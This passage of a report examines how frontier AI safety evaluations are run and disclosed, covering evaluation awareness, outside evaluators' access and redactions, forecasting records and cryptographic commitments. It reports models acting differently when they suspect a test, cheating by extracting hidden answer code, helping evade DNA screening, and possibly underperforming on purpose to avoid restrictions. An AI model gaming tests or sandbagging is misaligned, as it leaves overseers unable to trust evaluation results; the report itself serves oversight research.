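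Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Few developers publish anything this specific, and cheema credits Anthropic for trying to measure awareness and for acknowledging that awareness reduces confidence in the results. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema also finds the card's wording confusing on how common awareness is.

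An invented example shows why the effect matters. Suppose a model behaves badly in 2% of all audit transcripts, and awareness shapes its choices in 43% of them. If it never behaves badly in those cases, its rate in the other 57% must be about 3.5%. If it behaves badly in 4% of the cases where awareness plays a part, its rate in the rest is only about 0.5%. The overall score and the prevalence are the same in both, yet the estimate of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test differs sevenfold. (This assumes that the two groups of transcripts are otherwise alike, which they may not be.)

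*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside study, tested whether a model cheats less when told it is being evaluated. The experiment added one line to a task that tempts the model to cheat, identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that tests the newer model recognises could make it look more honest than it is.

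In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they tested did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations from real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the test shifted its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted it substantially in the other.

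These findings may be compatible, because peralice told the model in the extra line both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. A model's interpretation of a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. If so, a single prevalence figure such as 43% omits the more useful information, and evaluators have to measure even the direction of the effect for each model.

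No one, including Anthropic, has commented on cheema's post. The day after the post, Anthropic published its general advice on safety evaluations and wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic may have measured the effect of awareness without publishing the result.

The 43% figure should not be applied to biology or hacking tests, because the tasks differ and a model may have little reason to change its behaviour. But developers could run the same kind of comparison there, for example by giving a model a set of laboratory questions once as an ordinary request and once with a line explaining that a high score would lead to tighter restrictions. A large drop in score would show that the model can recognise a reason to underperform and act on it. No drop would be weaker evidence that it can't, since the model might have suspected a test both times.

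## What do outside evaluators disclose?

Outside evaluators don't have a release date to defend, so it should be easier for them to admit what they expected and what they left out. But they depend on the developer for access to the model, for much of what they know about it, and sometimes for permission to publish.

### Access, time, money and the right to publish

An evaluator's results apply only to the model versions it received. SecureBio asks developers for snapshots as close as possible to the planned release, and for others without safety filters or safety training. This lets it measure both the capabilities the public will get and those someone could reach by defeating the safeguards.

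A dated log can show that evaluators had less time than the length of the testing period suggests. METR included one in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR received one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on November 4 and another on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the second was final, then on November 12 that a bug might have affected it and METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR had to start again, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

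METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded by donations, though companies give it access and tokens that it also uses for its own research. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses whether it was paid, and refuses funding that depends on the results. It also won a contract from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and later one from the European Commission, which includes writing new tests for threats that current tests cover poorly. Government funding makes an evaluator less dependent on developers' fees, but the evaluator still needs developers to give it access before a release.

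Evaluators can avoid that dependence by testing models that anyone can download. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists, three had no company involvement, and all three were on DeepSeek or Qwen models. No developer could delay those reports, but METR had to wait until the models were public and had no one at the companies to question.

Publication rights vary widely. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR (2026) had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and reports no changes to its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The table compares these terms with those for METR (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, METR's *Frontier Risk Report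 (February to March 2026)*, and SecureBio's latest assessment.

| Assessment | What the evaluator received | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two checkpoints, some visible reasoning, written answers from OpenAI | Approve it, and block conclusions based on non-public information |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with raw reasoning | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit |
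| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 10 business days of access | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR signing off on the final version |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Several versions with different safeguards, over 18 days | Ask SecureBio to redact confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings |

SecureBio also commits to telling readers whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. METR similarly wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. With such a statement, readers can tell whether the published evidence is enough to assess the conclusions, and the evaluator reveals no secrets by making it.

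### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra from October 26, 2026 until its final report on November 13. It sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated launch candidates on November 6, so it had at most a week with the versions closest to release. For GPT-5.5 in April, SecureBio had access for eight days in total.

SecureBio tested variants of the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards. A developer can block harmful requests with classifiers outside the model or train the model itself to refuse them. One variant had the biological classifiers switched off, a "railfree" variant had neither kind of protection, and others had the full safeguards of the public release.

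The most important finding came from testing whether the model would help someone evade the screening companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, while GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio warns that this help could still transfer to dangerous sequences. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

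The variants with full safeguards refused every request. An evaluator with access only to those would have reported a perfect score and missed that one of the two protections had almost disappeared. The loss matters because attackers may get past the classifiers, and developers switch them off for some trusted users. The earlier models' results also set an expectation, since a refusal rate of 2.1% is much more surprising when the previous rate was 100%.

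OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, so the model's perfect score after the fix could mean that the fix restored refusals in general or only for requests like those in the test. SecureBio keeps some tasks private from everyone and regularly checks whether models perform differently on them. A high refusal rate on private tasks would be better evidence of a general fix than a second run of the same benchmark.

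SecureBio found mixed changes in capabilities and no distinct leap. The variant with classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than its predecessor on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on evading DNA screening, compared with 72.8% for the railfree GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio notes that its question-set scores are limited because they leave out refused questions. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 49 of the other 80 right, it scores 61% without the refusals and 49% if they count as wrong. The higher figure estimates the model's underlying ability only if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. That assumption looks reasonable here, because the four variants SecureBio plotted all scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test. But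 none of these figures measures how much help a member of the public would get.

OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance, and SecureBio kept control of the methods. This is probably the right arrangement, because the developer knows the model best, but an evaluator that relied entirely on the developer's advice could not tell if that advice was poor. SecureBio publishes its methods and limitations in a separate technical report, along with a check against AEF-1, a standard that it and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed for their own work.

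### Facts taken on the developer's word

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is one of the fullest published accounts of all three judgements. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or become able to survive and spread without human control. It estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate (AISI's figures use 80%) to be 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

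METR could compare this result with a quantitative expectation. Its earlier work had found that time horizons doubled every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently, and the new result fell between the predictions from those two trends. The test was undemanding, since the confidence interval spans a factor of almost five and many other results would also have counted as on trend. But readers can at least see what would have surprised METR.

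METR is similarly specific about elicitation. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's Codex scaffold appeared to do worse than METR's, although METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks. METR also reported how its estimate changed under different analysis choices. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, counting successful cheating raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and doing both raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes.

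These alternatives let readers test METR's conclusion. METR projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 and considered even 20 hours too low to pose the dangers it was assessing. Scaling the projection in proportion to the highest alternative estimate would give about 26 hours, which is above the 20 hours METR had considered. METR had good reasons to prefer its main estimate, because the model had plainly cheated and removing only failed tasks overstates its ability. Still, the choice of estimate affects the margin more than METR suggests when it describes the highest estimate as "far from concerning".

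Some of the facts METR needed were known only to OpenAI. It sent OpenAI a checklist and published a summary of the answers, including these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend that OpenAI expected from the growth in training compute.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results.
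- OpenAI had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. A reader who distrusts one of them can therefore work out which part of the conclusion to distrust. The last item is a written elicitation assumption, and its wording shows its scope. A technique that improved performance by a quarter might not count as drastic, and a technique that OpenAI had not discovered would not make the statement false. The item about training compute comes close to stating the developer's own prior, though the published summary includes no predicted score.

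METR also listed what it did not assess, including misuse, persuasion, alignment, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It had examined "lab sabotage", in which a model undermines work inside the company that built it, for GPT-5 but left most of it out this time. METR explained in a few sentences that it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and that a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

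Other METR reports use the same approach for different kinds of evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received internal documents and written answers, interviewed key employees, and tried to mark every conclusion that depended on these sources.

### When the test can't settle the question

Seven months later, METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol broke down. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR published three estimates of the time horizon:

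| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considered none of these robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based that conclusion on the long-term trend continuing and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR was open about this, so readers know that the test it ran barely changed what it already expected.

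METR also stated what would make it more worried in future. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in obvious ways, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would consider whether they had learned to hide their misbehaviour. Publishing this interpretation in advance is useful because readers would otherwise see a drop in detected misbehaviour as simply good news.

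As models improve, METR's own tests are less conclusive and it relies more on information from developers. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but reported that it could not establish one. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. METR then judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, based mainly on one test of AI research skill and on what Anthropic had told it. METR identifies its main evidence in all three reports. A list of developer assurances like the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be even more useful in such reports, because the developer supplies a larger share of the evidence.

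The UK's AISI had the opposite problem with a hacking test, because nobody knew whether it could be solved. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers of the Zero Energy network reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no exploitable flaw.

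EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its 12th attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI used as a control, failed every time. The newer models' successes proved that a route existed, which makes the older model's failures much more informative. The missing 12th attempt matters a little, because GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 100% if it is left out and 92% if it is counted as a failure. The fault is public, so readers can choose which rate to use.

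### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside evaluators should do more than confirm or reject companies' claims. Cotra considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify, and says there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. In Cotra's view, evaluators should therefore investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

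Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn about each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which rarely happens privately because there are social and legal obstacles to sharing with competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast development, could help set standards. Other researchers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, which is nearly impossible if they see only the evaluator's conclusion.

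Cotra admits that METR falls short of this. Its August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a methods appendix but did not include METR's prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the report about as well as she can. That may be true of the evidence METR presented, but without the prompts, nobody outside METR can repeat the analysis or check how different wording would have changed it.

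Her argument applies to capability tests, but publishing the prompts that got a model to design a better virus could help someone else design one, so evaluators would have to hold back some of their most informative evidence. They could still publish their expectations and token budgets, and name the areas they skipped.

### The case for confidential access

METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

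On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing power and training. Evaluators who see this material can instead publish reasoned conclusions about it. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

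Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

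Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra wants readers to be able to form their own view in such cases, but here they could not. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. The result is more informative than a test through an API would have been, but readers have to trust METR's judgement much more than they did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

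### Doubts about independence and influence

Critics question that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

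The point about authority is hard to answer while access remains voluntary, although state audit laws may change this. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it could not do this work without Anthropic's permission. But METR does publish facts that are awkward for itself and for developers, which an evaluator trying to please developers would have left out. These include OpenAI's power to block METR's conclusions and the extent of Anthropic's redactions.

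Legal scholars and journalists have raised similar doubts. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about both the field's independence and the state of its science. Even complete independence would not help an evaluator whose tests can no longer measure the newest models. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

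Even a sound finding may have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response and attributed it to the finding. In a broader group of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

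These figures measure public responses, so they probably understate what companies do. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra within days of SecureBio's preliminary findings, but the Belfer Center's definition counts such a change only if the company itself documents it and credits the evaluator. Readers can connect the change to the findings because of SecureBio's account. METR (2026) provided a similar record when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

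## How could evaluators write a record that is useful, honest and safe to publish?

Evaluators could record their expectations, elicitation assumptions and untested areas on about one page, filling in half before the first run and the other half after the last. The record below is an illustration written for this report, not an existing standard.

The example record covers an invented cyber test in which a model tries to break into ten small company networks without human help. The developer has promised stronger safeguards if the model solves six or more. The planned budget is $1,000 of computing per exercise. Three evaluators, A, B and C, complete the first part of the record before anyone runs the model.

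| Before testing | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Chance that the model solves six or more at the planned budget: A 10%, B 20%, C 40% |
| Meaning of each score | 0–3: well below the threshold. 4–5: below it, but close enough to repeat the test with a better scaffold. 6–10: at or above the threshold. The two lower readings apply only if we satisfy the stopping rule |
| Elicitation plan | Safeguards off; command line and code tools; three attempts per exercise; read the transcript of every failure |
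| Stopping rule | Keep doubling the budget, and stop when a doubling adds nothing |
| Untested areas | Industrial equipment (no access); several copies of the model working together (no time) |

They complete the second part when the money runs out.

| After testing | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Three solved at the planned budget, four at double, five at four times |
| Departures from the plan | We ran out of money before satisfying the stopping rule. We also repaired a file-transfer tool after two failed runs and repeated them |
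| Surprises | None at the planned budget. The continued rise surprised A and B, but nobody had recorded a forecast for larger budgets |
| Disagreements | A thinks the five unsolved exercises need skills the model lacks. C thinks most of them need only more computing |
| Revised judgement | Five and still rising. We do not conclude that the model is below the threshold. Chance of six or more at eight times the planned budget: A 35%, B 50%, C 70% |

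The evaluators changed their setup partway through, which is fine because they disclosed it. McCaslin and colleagues likewise allow evaluators to change a preregistered interpretation if they acknowledge the change. Vaccaro's preregistration template asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data. AI evaluators could add the same confirmation to the first part, and an auditor could check it against the computing logs.

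### Why "below the threshold" would be wrong

The model solved five exercises and the threshold is six, so the developer might want to report that the model is below it. The evaluators ruled this out in advance by making their interpretation of lower scores depend on the stopping rule. Each doubling of the budget added one exercise, and if that pattern continued, the model would solve a sixth at eight times the planned budget. Three results on ten exercises are too few to establish a trend, so the evaluators can't claim that the model would cross the threshold either and have to report "five and still rising".

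Evaluators can also estimate the cost of further testing. Running the five unsolved exercises at eight times the planned budget would cost up to $40,000. A reader could reasonably ask why a developer about to release the model would not pay that.

The stopping rule can end testing while the model is still improving. Suppose each of the five unsolved exercises has an independent 10% chance of being solved after the next doubling. The chance that the doubling adds nothing is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the evaluators would probably stop too early. If they required two doublings in a row with no new solutions, the chance of stopping at that point would fall to 35%. A test with more exercises would lower it further.

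### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier rule scores a forecast by its squared error, (q − o)², where q is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The model did not solve six exercises at the planned budget, so o = 0. A scores 0.01, B scores 0.04 and C scores 0.16, for a mean of 0.07. The average of the three forecasts is 23%, which scores 0.054. Whenever forecasters disagree, their average forecast scores better than the mean of their individual scores, which is a good reason to collect several forecasts.

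A has the best score, but one event is weak evidence of skill. A put the probability of this outcome at 90% and C put it at 60%, so a reader who had considered them equally credible would now favour A by odds of only 3 to 2.

Even if C had been exactly right about the 40% chance, A would have scored better 60% of the time. Over many such events C would have the better average score (0.24, against 0.33 for A), but the difference would be hard to distinguish from chance until there had been about 43 independent events, when the expected gap would reach twice its standard error.

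The evaluators could build a track record faster by forecasting each exercise separately, which gives ten forecasts per model. These would not be fully independent, since one broken tool could affect several exercises, but they would give more evidence of the evaluators' accuracy than a single forecast of the total.

They should also have forecast the results at larger budgets. A's low forecast covered only the planned budget, and the model later came within one exercise of the threshold. A good Brier score on such a narrow question does not show that A was right about the danger.

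### Reasons for not testing

Evaluators can have a good reason for skipping a test and still know nothing about what it would have found. The table sorts the possible reasons by what they imply for the conclusion.

| Reason | Example from a cyber evaluation | What it implies for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Voice fraud, for a model that cannot produce audio | The conclusion can stand if the reason is correct |
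| Covered by another test | Flaws in websites, which a separate benchmark measures | The conclusion can stand to the extent that the other test predicts this ability |
| Too hazardous | Attacks on working hospital networks | The risk estimate stays where it was, unless a safer substitute gives evidence |
| No access | Industrial equipment that the evaluators do not have | The conclusion excludes this area, and someone with access should test it |
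| No time | Several copies of the model working together | The conclusion is provisional until a named date |
| No method | Whether the model would hide its ability in every test | Nobody can yet draw a conclusion, and a larger budget would not help |

Areas that evaluators consider irrelevant are not strictly untested areas as defined earlier, but the main ones are still worth listing because a reader might know of a reason they are relevant, such as a plug-in that gives the model a voice.

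Only the first two reasons can support a claim of low risk. If the evaluators thought there was a 15% chance that several copies working together could cross the threshold, that estimate should stay the same whether they ran out of time to test it or decided the test was too hazardous. The hazard might even be a reason for more caution, since the evaluators were worried about what the model could do.

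Evaluators who skipped a test because they ran out of time may be tempted to write that it was "covered by another test". To prevent this, they could be required to name the other test, give its result and explain why the two abilities should be correlated.

McCaslin and colleagues ask for similar detail when a report has no human scores to compare with the model's. They accept that a comparison may be infeasible or uninformative, but want evaluators to support that claim with facts. In one of their examples, export controls would limit who could take part and require an approval that takes 6 to 12 months. Readers can check these details much more easily than a bare statement that a comparison was "not feasible".

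SecureBio promises to tell readers when it had too little access, and how this probably affects its judgement of the risk. A developer's own team could make the same promise about having too little time.

### What the record could give away

A published record could help attackers. The scaffold that the model used to solve five exercises might help someone break into a network, though C's forecast of 40% would not. The list of untested areas could also help them, since it shows where the developer knows least about its own model.

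The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body for leading AI developers, offers a way to divide the material. It proposes three levels of disclosure for biology evaluations:

- The public can see the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, can see full threat models, detailed methods and ways of enhancing the model.
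- Only those who need them for a decision can see specific vulnerabilities and private datasets.

Evaluators could publish most of the record, including their forecasts, score ranges, stopping rule, results and disagreements, and give the scaffold only to trusted bodies. The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish elicitation methods, although many favoured it. The Forum suggests that evaluators could publish how many hours they spent and general principles such as the use of tools. Readers could then judge how much effort the evaluators made, but not whether they used the right methods.

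This reply is weaker for untested areas. Evaluators can publish an entry as vague as "industrial equipment", but an entry vague enough to be useless to an attacker may also be useless to the reader. For the most sensitive gaps, evaluators may have to publish only the number of entries they omitted and their reasons for omitting them.

Evaluators should decide what to withhold before they see the results. The Forum allows the level of disclosure to depend on the outcome, for instance when a result reveals an unfixed vulnerability. This is sensible in a single case, but if a developer publishes every reassuring score and withholds the alarming ones, attackers can infer that a missing score was alarming. Delaying every sensitive result by the same amount of time would reveal less.

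Some experts cited by the Forum want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, partly so that outsiders can check the claim. There is also less for an attacker to misuse if the claim is true. But if it is false because the elicitation was weak, publishing the details could show attackers how to improve the elicitation.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. A forecast for an unreleased model could show competitors how fast the company is progressing, and a scaffold may itself be valuable. In most cases, the developer can address this by publishing its forecasts at release, when competitors can test the model themselves, and showing the scaffold only to an outside reviewer. Forecasts about the next model are harder to publish safely because they remain commercially sensitive after the current one is out.

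### Models that learn about their tests

Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which may include evaluation reports. A later model could learn the answers to test questions and score higher than its abilities warrant. It could also learn that solving six exercises leads to restrictions, and solve only five to avoid them.

Models learning test answers is already a problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. It cites another that found that scores rise with the amount of leaked data and with the size of the model.

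The record contains no test questions, so publishing it adds little to the risk that questions will leak. Evaluators also have ways to protect the questions themselves. SecureBio adds unique pieces of text, called canary strings, to its tests to help it find leaked tasks. It also withholds solutions from companies and gives them only overall scores, so that they can't train their models on particular tasks. Reed and colleagues think developers can publish one example question and keep many of the benefits of a private test.

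These measures do not stop a model from learning what a score means. The public can hold evaluators to their score ranges only if the evaluators publish them, and news articles will repeat the threshold without any canary string. Developers already publish many thresholds, so the record does not create this problem, but it does make the consequences of a particular score easier to find. Sealing the ranges until after the test would protect only the first model tested. The reply to this problem is one of the weakest, and evaluators may have to keep the ranges for some tests private and ask an outsider to attest to them.

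Trask and colleagues describe a way to keep both the test and the model secret using a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its operator cannot read it. The developer and the evaluator first check a signed hash of the software the enclave is running. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, returns only summary scores and shuts down.

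In a pilot, evaluators ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. They expect the encryption to add less than 5% to the computing cost. Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust that Google and the chip manufacturers would not collude.

The method suits a fixed set of questions better than it suits the invented cyber test. Evaluators who see only summary scores cannot read transcripts to find a broken tool, so they could badly underestimate the model even if they protect the test.

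### Redaction and attestation

When evaluators redact part of a record, they should show where they removed text, give the reason and state whether the missing text affects the conclusion. An attestation from an outsider who has read the full version gives readers more assurance.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed example. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

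Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside, but agreed with the redactions overall. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information it shared only in private correspondence. Some of that information affected METR's assessment. For example, METR dropped one criticism after Anthropic privately explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Readers know that METR dropped the criticism, but they have to trust METR about the reason.

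The value of an attestation depends on the reviewer's access, competence and independence. For the cyber test, the reviewer could confirm that the scaffold was at least as good as those available to criminals, which would be much more informative than saying only that they had reviewed the redacted material.

### A sealed deposit and a cryptographic fingerprint

The evaluators also need to prove that they wrote the forecast before the test. They could give the first part of the record to an auditor or government institute, which would time-stamp it and keep it sealed. The auditor or institute could later confirm the contents even if the developer never published them. This method is simple, but the developer has to trust someone else with the document.

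Evaluators can use a cryptographic commitment to publish proof early without revealing the text. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties it needs. The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the message from it, and binding, so that its author cannot feasibly open it later to reveal a different message.

The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string. A tiny change to the text produces a completely different string. The evaluators publish the string before testing and the text afterwards, and anyone can run the function on the text to check that the two match.

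A forecast needs one more ingredient because it is so short. Three forecasts in whole percentages have only about a million possible combinations, and a computer could hash them all in seconds to find the match. The evaluators therefore add a long random value, r, to the message, m. *IMMACULATE* (2026) writes the commitment as

c = Hash(m ‖ r)

where ‖ means that the two are joined together. The evaluators publish c at once and reveal m and r later. Without r, guessing the forecast is hopeless.

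Evaluators may want to reveal the forecast but keep the elicitation plan secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which lets someone prove one entry without revealing the others. The evaluators would hash each field with its own random value, then hash the results in pairs until one string remained, and publish that string. If the record had eight fields, they could later prove what the forecast was by revealing it, its random value and three other hashes.

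Anthropic already uses fingerprints for software vulnerabilities that its models find. On November 2, 2026, its public ledger had 7,349 entries, each a hash of the details of one finding. Until Anthropic reports a vulnerability to the software's maintainers, the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds its severity ratings after sending the report, and names the project and type of bug when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay visible.

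Evaluators could copy most of this, but not how Anthropic dates entries. Anthropic takes each date from its own records, and notes that this date can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. Readers need to be able to check that a forecast was made before the results, so its date should come from an outside service or from the public posting of the hash.

Withdrawn entries must stay visible, because otherwise a dishonest team could publish eleven fingerprints, one for each possible score from zero to ten, and open only the one that matched the result. Each test should have one numbered commitment and a date by which the team must open it. Even then, a fingerprint shows only that the text has not changed, not that the forecast was sincere or that the team had not secretly run the test first.

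### Outside forecasters and delayed release

Independent forecasters can help readers judge whether the insiders' forecasts are sincere, because their own jobs do not depend on the model's release. The developer could give a few outsiders the test description and the previous model's score, and ask for forecasts before sharing any results. The outsiders would know less about the new model than A, B and C, so a difference between the two groups would not prove that the insiders were biased. If the insiders' forecasts were lower on every test and less accurate, readers would have reason to suspect bias.

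Evaluators can also delay publishing sensitive details. The Frontier Model Forum suggests waiting until the developer has fixed a vulnerability, or for a set period such as 12 months. Waiting suits a safeguard that the developer can repair, but it is less useful for an elicitation method that works on many models, because the method may still help attackers after a year. The developer may also have replaced the model several times by then, leaving readers unable to use the details to question its release.

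### Lawyers and deadlines

A developer's lawyers may object that the record creates evidence against the developer. If the developer released the model and criminals used it to attack a hospital, a plaintiff could point out that C had given the model a 40% chance of reaching the threshold.

One reply is that a dated record can show care and good faith, and that courts can often order companies to hand over internal messages anyway. A developer that publishes its uncertainty is also less likely to break laws against misleading statements, such as California's SB 53. But none of this protects the company from liability, so a lawyer could reasonably prefer that C never wrote the number down. The reply is weak unless lawmakers protect honest forecasts or require every developer to make them. Until then, some companies may show the record only to an auditor.

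Release deadlines are a more ordinary obstacle. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that safety teams work to aggressive commercial schedules. When the researchers wrote sample answers for their standard, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they also provide a fill-in-the-blank template. The record described here is shorter, and three people could probably complete the first part in an hour or two.

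Running the tests takes much longer than recording them. After its eight days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio described the model's results on agent tasks as "strong albeit less conclusive" than those on its question sets. Evaluators with so little time could use a record to show which conclusions were provisional. A deadline may explain why they did not meet a stopping rule, but it is a poor reason to leave out the record.

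### Judgement, routine and sincerity

Some evaluators fear that fixed score ranges would replace expert judgement with arithmetic. A model might solve six exercises by exploiting the same unrealistic flaw in each, or solve only four but use a new and alarming method.

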